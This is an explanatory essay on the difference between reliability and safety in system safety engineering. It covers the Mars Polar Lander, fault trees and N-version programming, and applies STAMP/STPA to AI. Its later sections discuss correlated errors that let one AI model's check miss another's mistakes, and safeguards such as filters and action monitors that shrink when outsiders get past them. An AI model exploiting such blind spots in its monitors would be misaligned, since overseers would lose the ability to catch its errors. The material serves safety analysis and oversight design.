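# Reliability and Safety in System Safety Engineering, and What the Distinction Means for AI

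## What do engineers mean by reliability and by safety?

System safety engineering aims to prevent accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, missiles, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. It took shape in the United States after the Second World War, at about the same time as reliability engineering, which tries to make equipment break down less often. System safety engineers hold that reliability and safety are different properties, though people easily confuse them because a car that never breaks down seems safe. They argue that a system can have either property without the other, and that improving one sometimes makes the other worse. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the best-known advocate of this position, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

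Whether she is right depends a good deal on what the words mean, and engineers use them more narrowly than other people do.

### Reliability and failure

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines reliability as the probability of performing as required over a stated time interval, under given conditions. These conditions include the mode of operation, the stress on the item, its surroundings and its maintenance, so a reliability figure for a pump in a heated building does not apply to the same pump on an oil platform.

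The phrase "as required" ties reliability to a specification. A component or system fails when it stops doing, or does not do, what its specification requires. A light bulb that burns out has failed. In Leveson's example, a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because they did everything their designers built them to do, so they were reliable despite the collision. Leveson adds that if nobody has specified or even assumed any requirements, no behaviour can count as a failure.

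Engineers write R(t) for the probability that an item in working order at time zero has not failed by time t. In the simplest case the failure rate, λ, is constant, so an item that has run for a year is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. In each short interval dt a fraction λ dt of the surviving items fails. That gives dR/dt = −λR, and since R(0) = 1 the solution is

R(t) = exp(−λt)

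with a mean time to failure of 1/λ. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the reliability handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, works through the case of λ = 0.01 per hour at 100 hours. Here λt = 1, so R(100) = exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the probability that the item has failed by then is about 0.63. The mean time to failure is exactly 100 hours, which means that nearly two items in three never reach the "mean" life. The formula suits the long middle stretch of a product's life, after the early defects have shown themselves and before parts wear out.

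The same arithmetic shows why machines with many parts are hard to make reliable. If a machine works only when every part works, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs. Suppose a machine has 100 parts, each with a hundredth of the failure rate of NIST's item, or λ = 0.0001 per hour. Each part has a 0.99 probability of lasting 100 hours, but the probability that the whole machine lasts that long is again about 0.37.

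### Losses, hazards and safety

Safety engineers start by defining the outcomes they want to prevent. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for analysing hazards, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a polluted river, a failed mission, or a leak of sensitive information. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) also counts destroyed property and lost missions alongside deaths. An accident is an event that causes a loss. Someone has to list the losses before any engineering starts, and this requires a judgement about what matters that cannot be calculated.

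A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material and the loss is the deaths downwind. Whether a release causes deaths depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. The plant's engineers control neither, but they have some control over the release. Similarly, two aircraft that come closer than the minimum separation are in a hazardous state even if they pass without touching. Flying can also lead to a crash, but "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly.

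"Brake failure" is not a hazard under this definition either, but one possible cause of a hazard, such as a vehicle coming too close to an obstacle. Other causes could produce the same state even with working brakes. The US military uses the word more loosely. Its standard, quoted in SEBoK's *System Safety*, an article in an online guide to systems engineering, defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned ..." that does harm. A cracked hydraulic line would qualify. The narrower definition has the advantage of not steering the analyst towards broken parts before the analysis begins.

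Safety is freedom from losses, and it belongs to the whole system in its environment. No working system meets this definition literally, and Leveson (2003) concedes in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that nothing is absolutely safe. In practice, somebody decides how much risk to accept. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the current edition of the military standard, defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the designated authority will accept without further mitigation. This reasoning can become circular. In a story reprinted in Leveson's white paper, an interviewer asked the head of the US aviation regulator how he could still consider the DC-10's baggage door safe after its failure in the Paris crash. He answered, "Of course it is safe, we certified it."

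### How the two properties come apart

*Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a chemical plant that fills every order on time for years while leaking toxic material into the surrounding area. The plant as a whole is reliable, not just its individual parts, yet it is unsafe.

If a chemical plant's specification includes "no leaks", a leak counts as a failure, and a perfectly reliable plant won't leak. Leveson calls such rules constraints. They limit how the plant may pursue its purpose (do not poison the neighbours), while requirements come from the purpose itself (make chemicals). Good engineers try to include the constraints in the specification, but perfect reliability ensures safety only if the list of constraints is complete and correct, and nobody can promise that for a new kind of system. Because engineers measure reliability against the specification, a leak that it doesn't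 rule out can do damage without counting as a failure.

Leveson uses a pressurised tank to show how reliability and safety can conflict. Thickening the walls raises the bursting pressure further above the working pressure, so the tank fails less often and its mean time to failure goes up. But when it does burst, it bursts at a higher pressure and may do more damage. Whether the thicker tank is less safe depends on how much rarer and how much more destructive its bursts are. If bursts become ten times rarer and each is twice as destructive, the expected damage falls to a fifth of what it was. If a burst that used to dent a pipe now kills everyone in the next room, the thicker tank may be less safe even though it bursts less often. The failure rate alone cannot show which tank is safer, because the reliability function R(t) does not measure how bad a failure is.

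*Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on machine-learning systems, uses the same tank example but adds a relief valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high. The tank can then be safer even if its walls are thinner and less reliable.

It is also easy to build a system that is safe but unreliable. A delivery robot that halts whenever its software is unsure whether a pedestrian is in its path might halt every few metres on a wet evening, and deliver parcels hours late or not at all. It would constantly fail to meet a specification of delivery within the hour, but it would not run anyone over. Engineers call a design that switches to a harmless state in this way fail-safe. Such a design works only where a harmless state exists. A nuclear reactor can shut down, as Leveson's white paper notes, but an aircraft in the air cannot always switch its systems off, and halting is not harmless when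 the robot is halfway across a road. Making a system fail-safe usually also makes it less useful. For example, the most effective protections against the accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon also make it less likely to detonate when its owners want it to.

People can also be safe but unreliable. An operator who ignores the written procedure because following it would cause an accident is, strictly speaking, performing unreliably. Leveson applies the argument to whole organisations, and disputes the claim that "high-reliability organisations", said to run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious errors, are safe because they are reliable.

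Reliability still matters for safety. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, show unreliable and unsafe behaviour as overlapping regions, and the overlap is large in some industries. When a part's failure is itself the hazard, making the part more reliable makes the system safer. Leveson and Thomas list loss of airframe integrity as a hazard, so a wing that is less likely to break makes an aircraft safer. The same is true of the tank's relief valve, because if it sticks shut, the tank's thin walls are exposed to the full pressure.

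Commercial aviation has built much of its safety practice on this overlap. Manufacturers trace each hazard to the components that could cause it and give every component a reliability target. Leveson accepts that the approach has succeeded and attributes part of its success to aircraft designs that change slowly, so that lessons from old accidents still apply. She reports that when manufacturers introduced electronic flight controls and screen-based cockpits, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began to make different kinds of error.

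### Where the two disciplines came from

At first engineers did not separate reliability from safety. According to Høyland and Rausand's *A brief history of reliability* (1994), the technical concept of reliability appeared just after the First World War, when people wanted to compare aircraft with one, two and four engines. They measured reliability as the number of accidents per hour of flight.

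The mathematics of component reliability dates from the German V-1 missile. The first ten missiles all failed, exploding on the launch pad or falling into the English Channel, although their builders had taken care to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a mathematician consulting on the project, showed that the reliability of parts in series is the product of their individual reliabilities, which explained how a missile made of good parts could be unreliable. After the war, the armed forces bought more and more electronics full of vacuum tubes that burned out, so the US Department of Defense set up an advisory group on the problem, known as AGREE. Saleh and Marais, in *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering*, treat the group's 1957 report as foundational for the new discipline. The discipline's standard remedies are to duplicate parts, keep spares on standby,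 build in a margin of strength, and replace parts on a schedule, all of which address failure rates.

System safety grew out of aircraft and missile accidents. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died in them. Pilots received most of the blame, but many flight engineers doubted that they deserved it and argued that manufacturers should design safety into an aircraft as they design in performance. The intercontinental missiles that followed had no pilots, so their frequent explosions could not be blamed on pilot error. Four of the Air Force's 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos during tests within 18 months of entering service. In one case, the designers of the silo's elevator had sized its counterweights for lifting a fuelled missile to the surface. They had not considered that the crew would have to lower the missile, still full of fuel, after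 an exercise. The drive mechanism could not hold the missile over the last five feet, and it fell and exploded.

Investigators traced a large share of these early accidents to deficiencies in design, operations and management. Repairing the faults in the Atlas would have cost so much that the Air Force retired it early and moved quickly to its successor, the Minuteman. In 1962 the Air Force published the first military specification for system safety, and the Minuteman became the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. The first general standard, MIL-STD-882, followed in 1969. NASA adopted the approach after the Apollo fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. Until then, its safety staff had focused on protecting workers from industrial injury.

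Defense Secretary William Perry abolished the standard in 1994 along with all other military standards, and the Defense Department later readopted it in what Leveson considers a watered-down form. The current edition dates from 2012 and was amended in September 2023. A presentation from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) describes a working group assigned to recommend whether to revise the standard or replace it with a non-government one.

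### The dispute over AI

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They check their models largely through model evaluation, which means giving a model tasks or simulated situations and scoring what it does. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and nobody yet has a method that guarantees it.

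The old definitions are hard to apply to machine-learned models. The *Safety* chapter points out that such a model has no meaningful functional specification, and that it may not even be possible to state what a correct output would be. If failure means departing from a specification, then the model's failure rate depends heavily on which requirement the tester chose. The chapter advises engineers to treat every model as an unreliable component and to look for safety in the system around it. However, its examples are systems such as traffic-sign detectors, which make mistakes but do not pursue goals, and it is not obvious how far the advice applies to systems that do.

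People who worry about serious harm from AI disagree about whether the danger comes mainly from gaps in scientific knowledge or from the way the organisations building AI operate. Engineering history has a precedent for each view. In the early nineteenth century high-pressure steam engines spread through industry, and their boilers kept exploding. Engineers added safety devices, but these failed because nobody understood what went on inside a boiler until well after the middle of the century. If AI is in the same position, careful management can do little until alignment research succeeds. At one Atlas missile silo, by contrast, managers continued a test against the safety engineer's advice, despite every indication that the oxygen concentration was about to cause a catastrophe, and the fire destroyed the missile. They could have stopped the test without any new science. Leveson's accident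 model, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of controlling equipment, people and institutions together, so it might apply to both cases. Whether it does depends on how much of the serious risk from AI comes from each source.

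## How can an accident happen when no component has failed?

Leveson argues that safety should be kept separate from reliability because an accident can happen even when every component does what its specification requires. In these cases, which engineers call component-interaction accidents, the loss comes from the way the components work together. The sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued in 1984 that unforeseen interactions make some accidents "normal" in complex systems. NASA probably lost a spacecraft to a component-interaction accident in 1999, and the investigators described in unusual detail how it happened.

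### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

The Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. Its controllers lost the signal, as expected, when the lander turned to enter the atmosphere and its antenna swung away from Earth, but they never regained it. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to work from design documents, code and tests on similar hardware. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, set up a review board. Its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives early shutdown of the descent engines as the probable cause. The board could not rule out other causes, but it had little doubt about this one.

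The lander was meant to descend by parachute, unfold its three legs at about 1,500 metres, drop the parachute and slow itself with its engines. Each leg carried a magnetic sensor that signalled when the foot touched the ground. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, because their thrust could otherwise tip the lander over. Any one leg could trigger the shutdown. To guard against stray pulses, the software read each sensor 100 times a second and registered a touchdown only after two positive readings in a row. It would not act on a touchdown until the radar showed that the lander had descended to 40 metres.

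According to the board's reconstruction, the legs jolted the sensors as they unfolded, causing a brief false signal. In tests, the average length of this signal ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software took a reading every 10 milliseconds, so a signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two positive readings in a row. A signal of between 10 and 20 milliseconds could also do so, depending on the timing, but a shorter one never did. After two positive readings in a row, the software recorded that the leg had touched down, and it kept that record after the signal ended.

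About a minute later, at a height of 40 metres, the software checked the sensors. It would ignore any sensor signalling touchdown at that height, because that sensor had to be broken. But the false signal had already stopped, so the sensor correctly showed no contact and passed the check. The software was now allowed to act on a touchdown signal and still had the false one stored, so it cut the engines. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second and would have sped up to about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour, by the time it hit the ground, which was enough to destroy it.

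No component in this sequence clearly failed. The false signal was a known characteristic of the sensors, and the engines stopped when the software commanded them to. The software also followed its written requirements, which called for 100 readings a second, a check for bad sensors at 40 metres, and a shutdown after two successive positive readings from any good sensor. The requirements for the whole lander also had a sentence ruling out any use of the sensor data above a set height (first 12 metres, later 40), but somebody left it out when copying the requirements into the software specification. Even the original sentence did not mention the false signals, so a programmer who read it might not have known its purpose.

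A sensible rule from earlier missions made things worse. Sudden jumps in the processor's workload had caused trouble before, so the software had to start reading the sensors well before the lander entered the atmosphere. Without that rule, it could have started reading them after the legs opened.

The engineers had several chances to notice the problem. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. Two weeks later a group reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend, and nobody mentioned the signal. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but they had wired the sensors wrongly because of an error in a drawing, so the software received no signal. They corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but they did not unfold the legs again. The team also tested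 a sensor stuck permanently in the "on" position. The software correctly detected and ignored it, and the engineers became more confident in the code.

Engineers discovered the error by chance after the loss, while testing the lander for the next mission. One of them pressed the touchdown button too early, let go when he realised his mistake, and was surprised to see the engines cut out prematurely. The fix was a single line of code that cleared the stored value.

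*A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, a set of lecture slides by Leveson, describes a case from military aviation. Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and in a planned test, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software's designers had programmed it to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed for the shot. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Nobody involved in the test knew about the substitution rule. The rule is reasonable in combat, where the pilot wants a missile that can reach its target, but in this test the pilot was relying on the software to fire the missile he had selected.

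### Why chain-of-events models miss such accidents

Most standard tools of safety analysis treat an accident as the end of a chain of failures. Engineers developed the best known, the fault tree, for complex programmes such as the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top of a page, lists what could directly cause it, then the causes of those causes, down to basic events such as a valve sticking shut. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of causes that must occur together and adds the probabilities of causes that are each enough on their own. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. If a reactor loses its cooling only when two pumps fail, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the analyst calculates a one-in-a-million chance of losing cooling.

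The Swiss cheese model, from the psychologist James Reason, is more a picture than a calculation. Each layer of defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) call it an older model that assumes failure is random. That is a little unfair to Reason, who thought that designers and managers made many of the holes long before the accident. But the model does encourage people to think that another slice must help, when it helps only if its holes are in different places.

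Leveson objects that all these methods rest on the assumptions that component failures cause losses, that the failures are independent, and that they happen at random. A worn bearing fits this description fairly well. The Polar Lander's software does not, because it would have cut the engines every time a leg's signal lasted long enough. The software has no failure rate to enter into the calculation because it was not failing in the sense the calculation requires.

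Leveson's clearest example of the independence assumption comes from nuclear power. A serious release requires a disturbance in the plant, a failure of the protection system, and physical barriers that fail or prove inadequate. If a disturbance occurs once in ten years and each of the two defences fails once in a thousand times, multiplying gives one release in ten million years. Engineers justified the multiplication on the grounds that the defences worked on different physical principles, so whatever disabled one should not affect the other. Leveson argues that this justification no longer holds when software replaces the physical devices.

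She also says that every accident she has seen had a probabilistic risk assessment showing that it could not happen. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because she studies accidents and has less reason to look at assessments for plants that ran safely. The slides also cite two evaluations, one from the 1980s and one from 2002, in which the results of such assessments varied by three to four orders of magnitude. This is stronger evidence against the assessments, because estimates that vary so much are not much use for deciding whether a plant is safe enough.

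The Polar Lander is a partial counterexample to the claim that fault trees miss these accidents. After NASA lost the lander's sister craft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that could go wrong with the landing. Their fault tree included a premature touchdown signal, but they had no concerns after Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, described the software's design and testing to them. They issued their final report two days before the landing.

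So the tree included the right event, but the experts lacked a correct account of how the sensors and the code behaved together, which a fault tree does not supply. They asked whether the software worked as its designers intended, and as far as the designers knew, it did. After the loss, engineers working from another fault tree read the code for a different function, the switch to a backup radio receiver. They found that after landing, the software would not start counting down to the switch until it had received a command, which could not arrive if the main receiver was dead. This too was a design error. Fault trees seem able to direct analysts to the right part of a system, but the analysts still have to work out how its components will behave.

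### When two checks share a mistake

The independence assumption also matters outside fault trees, because people usually respond to the risk of error by adding another check. Suppose a company has a reviewer and a tester check its code, and each misses 1% of errors. If their misses are independent, the probability that an error gets past both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. Now suppose all the errors they miss come from one wrong requirement. The reviewer compares the code with that requirement and the tester writes tests from it, so both pass the same errors. Together they still miss 1%, so the second check adds nothing.

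The general rule is that

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

and the whole question is how far the last term lies above 1%. A little sharing goes a long way. If one in ten of each check's misses comes from the shared requirement and the rest are independent, the two checks together miss 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%), or about 0.108%. That is eleven times the figure for full independence. Further checks based on the same requirement can never bring it below 0.1%.

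Something like this happened on the Polar Lander. The people who tested individual pieces of software aimed to verify the stated requirements. The specification left out the sentence about height, so their list of things to test did too.

In the 1970s software engineers hoped to get independence by having separate teams write the same program, a technique called N-version programming that dates from 1978. The versions run side by side and the system takes the majority answer, so if one of three is wrong, the other two override it. John Knight and Leveson tested the idea in 1986. They had 27 graduate and senior undergraduate students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without talking to one another. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment,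 and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

If versions fail independently, and version i fails on a random input with probability pᵢ, then no version fails with probability P₀ = ∏(1 − pᵢ). Exactly one fails with probability P₁, the sum over all versions of pᵢ times the probability that every other version succeeds. Two or more fail together with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, this comes to about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, with a standard deviation of about 11. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

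Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe the programs as individually extremely reliable. They concluded that engineers must use the technique with care and allow for dependent errors when estimating its reliability, not that they should abandon it. Their subjects were students, which Shape of Code suggests raised the error rate, since later experiments found much lower rates. But those experiments also found shared mistakes, in varying proportions.

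AI has made the question practical again, because a program that once took a student weeks now takes very little work. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and AI coding agents, which write and test programs on their own. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 made no mistakes, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

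Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 contains them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake will wrongly report that they do not fit in a circle of radius 6. Agents from different companies made the mistake in all three languages.

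Voting among redundant programs still helped, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group failed on 419. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, an average group would have failed on less than one input in the million.

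In these experiments, unlike in the loss of the Polar Lander, the programs did fail, because they gave answers that the specification ruled out. The experimenters could count these failures by comparing each program with a reference version. If the specification had been wrong, a faithful reference version would have been wrong too, and a program could have matched it on every input and still launched an interceptor at the wrong time. The counts therefore leave out mistakes that programs share because their specification is wrong, which are the kind that matters most for Leveson's argument.

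Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared mistakes across a much wider range of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and coding agents. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the public leaderboard HELM, focusing on cases where two models were both wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The real models agreed 60% of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

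Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for which company had made each model. The researchers then had some of the models grade the others' answers, which is now a common way to evaluate AI. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

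Chance may be too low a baseline here, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and human students also tend to pick the same ones. The answer key may also be wrong on some questions, and two good models that both answer those correctly would count as sharing an error. That would affect accurate models most, because they make few other errors. So the 60% figure probably overstates how much the models share mistakes of their own. But someone who uses one model to check another won't catch a wrong answer that both give, whatever the reason they agree.

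### Is "no component failed" only a matter of wording?

A reliability engineer could object that the Polar Lander's design did fail. Somebody left a requirement out of the specification, which made the specification itself defective. The review board itself refers to software errors. If we judge the code by the requirements for the whole lander, which restricted the use of the sensor data, it did not do what was required and so failed by the ordinary definition. We can say that no component failed only if we judge each part by its own specification. One could likewise call the missile test a failure of design or of training.

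If every mistake by a designer, manager or specification writer counts as a component failure, then almost any accident involves one. But a definition that broad gives engineers very little guidance on what to do. Leveson argues that preventing failures and preventing hazards take different kinds of engineering, which sometimes conflict.

The usual remedies for unreliability would not have helped the lander. A sensor that never broke would have given the same false signal when the legs unfolded, and a backup computer running the same code would have cut the engines at the same moment. Extra sensors would have made a premature shutdown more likely, because a false signal from any leg was enough to cause one. The designers let any leg trigger the shutdown so that one dead sensor would not leave the engines running on the ground, which made the shutdown after landing more reliable but the descent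 less safe. After the loss, investigators unfolded the three legs of a similar lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and by their analysis three of the six signals would have cut the engines. Six is a very small sample, but if each leg has a one-in-two chance of causing a premature shutdown, the chance that at least one of the three does so is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

The lander needed one more line of code, and to get it written, someone who knew about the false signals had to talk to someone who knew how the software stored them. Most of the board's recommendations are of this kind. It wanted engineers to document how every sensor behaves, including its stray signals, to attend reviews of software that uses their equipment, and to repeat any test found to be flawed. It also suggested drawing up a fault tree before planning the tests. None of these steps lowers the failure rate of any part,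 which supports Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. But a company could take all of them without adopting a new theory of accidents, so the case for STAMP needs more evidence than the Polar Lander provides.

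## How does STAMP explain accidents, and how does STPA look for hazards?

STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, treats an accident as the result of inadequate control. Investigators using it ask which limits on the system's behaviour should have held, and why the people and devices responsible did not enforce them. Leveson introduced the model in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and expanded it in *Engineering a Safer World*. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, applies the same idea before an accident to find hazards and their possible causes.

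### Safety as a control problem

Safety is a property of the whole system, so nobody can say whether a valve is safe without knowing which plant it is in and what flows through it. Leveson calls such properties emergent because they arise from interactions among the parts. To keep a system safe, engineers set safety constraints on how its parts may behave together. These constraints play the role in STAMP that failure events play in a fault tree.

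Leveson illustrates this with an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

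The missing constraint, in Leveson's wording, was that water must be flowing whenever the catalyst starts to flow, so the software must open the water valve first. This constraint seems too weak, because some water was already flowing when the reactor overheated. It should also set a minimum water flow.

STAMP uses "control" very broadly. In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson counts interlocks, backup parts, maintenance procedures, regulations, insurance and a company's culture as controls. STAMP therefore still covers broken parts, since a backup is one way to control the effects of a breakdown. But if nearly everything is a control, every accident involves inadequate control by definition, and no accident could count against the model. Leveson largely accepts this. She writes in her slides that models of causation are not right or wrong, only more or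 less useful. That position is reasonable, but it makes the case for STAMP depend on whether people who use it find hazards that others miss.

### The four conditions for control

Leveson takes her account of control from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who wrote an early textbook of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. He gave four conditions:

1. The controller has a goal.
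2. The controller can affect the state of the process.
3. The controller has a model of the process.
4. The controller can find out what state the process is in.

A thermostat meets all four. Its goal is a room at 20°C, it can switch the boiler on and off, its very simple model is that the boiler makes the room warmer, and it has a thermometer. If somebody mounts it directly above a radiator, it will keep the air around itself at 20°C while the rest of the room stays cold. Every part of it still works, but it no longer meets the fourth condition. (Control engineers have mathematical versions of the second and fourth conditions, which they call controllability and observability.)

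STAMP relies most on the third condition to explain accidents. A process model is what a controller believes about the process or, for a program, the values it has stored and the rules for changing them. Leveson says that accidents, especially those without a component failure, most often happen because a controller's process model does not match the real state of the process. The controller then gives a command that would have been right if its process model had been correct.

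Two landing accidents show how this happens. Thrust reversers help aircraft slow down after landing but are dangerous in flight, so software prevents pilots from using them until the aircraft is on the ground. When an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a very wet runway, its wheels slid on the water and did not spin as the software required. The software's process model still showed the aircraft as airborne, so the software blocked the pilots' command, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

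In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev Tu-204 touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, and the software again blocked the reversers. This time the pilots thought the reversers were deploying as usual, and they increased engine power to stop sooner. The engines instead drove the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment. In both accidents the software lacked the correct state of the aircraft, but the Moscow pilots were also wrong about the reversers, while the Warsaw pilots had known their aircraft's true state.

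Process models go wrong mainly through poor feedback. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators relied on an indicator that showed whether a valve had received power, not whether it had moved. Missing feedback can also cause damage that looks like the result of carelessness. The *STPA Handbook* describes a flight simulator in Austria whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so pilots kept pressing harder. Programming the simulator to dip was a better remedy than stronger pedals or stricter training, which would not have supplied the missing feedback.

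### Controllers above controllers

Most controllers are under someone else's control. Pilots control an aircraft's automation, air traffic controllers direct the pilots, the airline sets their procedures, a regulator supervises the airline, and a legislature funds the regulator and defines its powers in law. In STAMP, this hierarchy is a safety control structure. Each level imposes constraints on the one below and receives feedback from it. Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it. The two are linked because, for example, an aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines what its safety analysis assumed, and airlines have to report back what happens in service.

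The levels matter when investigators look for a cause. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, had clearance to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot typed "R", the beacon's identifier on the approach chart, but in the navigation computer "R" meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for that keystroke, including the crew's failure to check the entry, the airline's training, the mismatch between chart and computer, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each fully explains the event, so the choice of one depends more on the investigator than on the crash. A STAMP analysis includes them all, each at the level where somebody could have acted. In *Safety-III*, Leveson goes further and says that there is no such thing as a root cause.

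There can also be gaps between the responsibilities of different controllers. After a Milstar military satellite was lost in a launch accident, investigators found that nobody had tested the launch vehicle's software with the data tape it would use on the flight, because everyone assumed somebody else had done it.

### How control wears away

A control structure that works on the first day may not work five years later. Leveson's main example is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. Under pressure to cut costs, managers had switched off the refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce before a worker left out a metal disk while washing a pipe. No single decision made the plant dangerous, and an investigator who stopped at the missing disk would overlook the earlier ones. Leveson argues that if the disk had been in place, some other small error would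 have caused the accident. Nobody can test this claim, but a similar leak had occurred the year before, with less severe results.

She draws on Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher who argued that organisations under competitive pressure drift towards the limits of safe behaviour. People keep looking for cheaper and faster ways to work, and each change seems sensible to whoever makes it. Because the drift is systematic, managers could in principle predict it and watch for it.

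Control also weakens when one part of a system changes and the others do not. The psychologist Jacques Leplat called this asynchronous evolution. The Ariane 5 rocket reused the Ariane 4's motion-sensing software even though it flew a different trajectory, and this contributed to the loss of its first flight. The designers of early pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly while a doctor programmed the device. When doctors began to implant pacemakers in children, the safety analysis no longer applied, even though the device had not changed.

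The feedback that should reveal these changes can weaken too. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, hot gas had eroded the seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights, and engineers had raised concerns about the seals in cold weather. The managers who decided on launches did not handle this information adequately. A run of successes makes this more likely. In *Safety-III*, Leveson observes that when no losses occur, people conclude that the risk has fallen, although only their perception of it has changed. If they then relax their precautions, the risk rises.

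### The four steps of STPA

STPA turns STAMP into a procedure. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) labels its four steps as the losses to prevent, the model, the behaviour to prevent, and how that behaviour could occur. An imaginary AI developer can serve as an example. Its release board, a group of senior staff, can approve, restrict or withdraw an AI model.

The analysts first agree on the losses, which here might be (L-1) death or injury, (L-2) damage to other people's data or computer systems, and (L-3) a leak of sensitive information. They then draw a boundary around the parts that the developer has some control over: its board, its staff, the model and the safeguards. Attackers and the customers' own systems are part of the environment outside that boundary.

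The hazard is:

H-1: A model has more authority than its safeguards cover. [L-1, L-2, L-3]

Authority means what the model can do without asking a person, such as running code, sending email or changing a database. Safeguards include filters on requests, programs that monitor the model's actions, and isolated computers for it to work on. H-1 avoids the word "unsafe", as the *STPA Handbook* advises, because that word would make the definition of the hazard circular.

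Inverting the hazard gives the constraint. If A is the set of permissions the model holds and S is the set its safeguards cover, then

A ⊆ S

must hold at every moment, not only on the day of release. The constraint can fail because A grows or because S shrinks. The board's votes change only A, while S can shrink without any vote, for instance when outsiders learn to get past a filter. The handbook also recommends a constraint for when prevention fails. Here it would be that if a model does hold authority that its safeguards do not cover, somebody must detect this and reduce the authority before a loss occurs.

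**Control structure.** Next the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. Executives set the board's rules and budget. The board instructs a deployment team, which sets the model's permissions and runs the safeguards. Evaluators send the board test results, and a monitoring team reports on how the model behaves in use. An arrow from the board to the deployment team shows that the board can send instructions, whether or not the team follows them.

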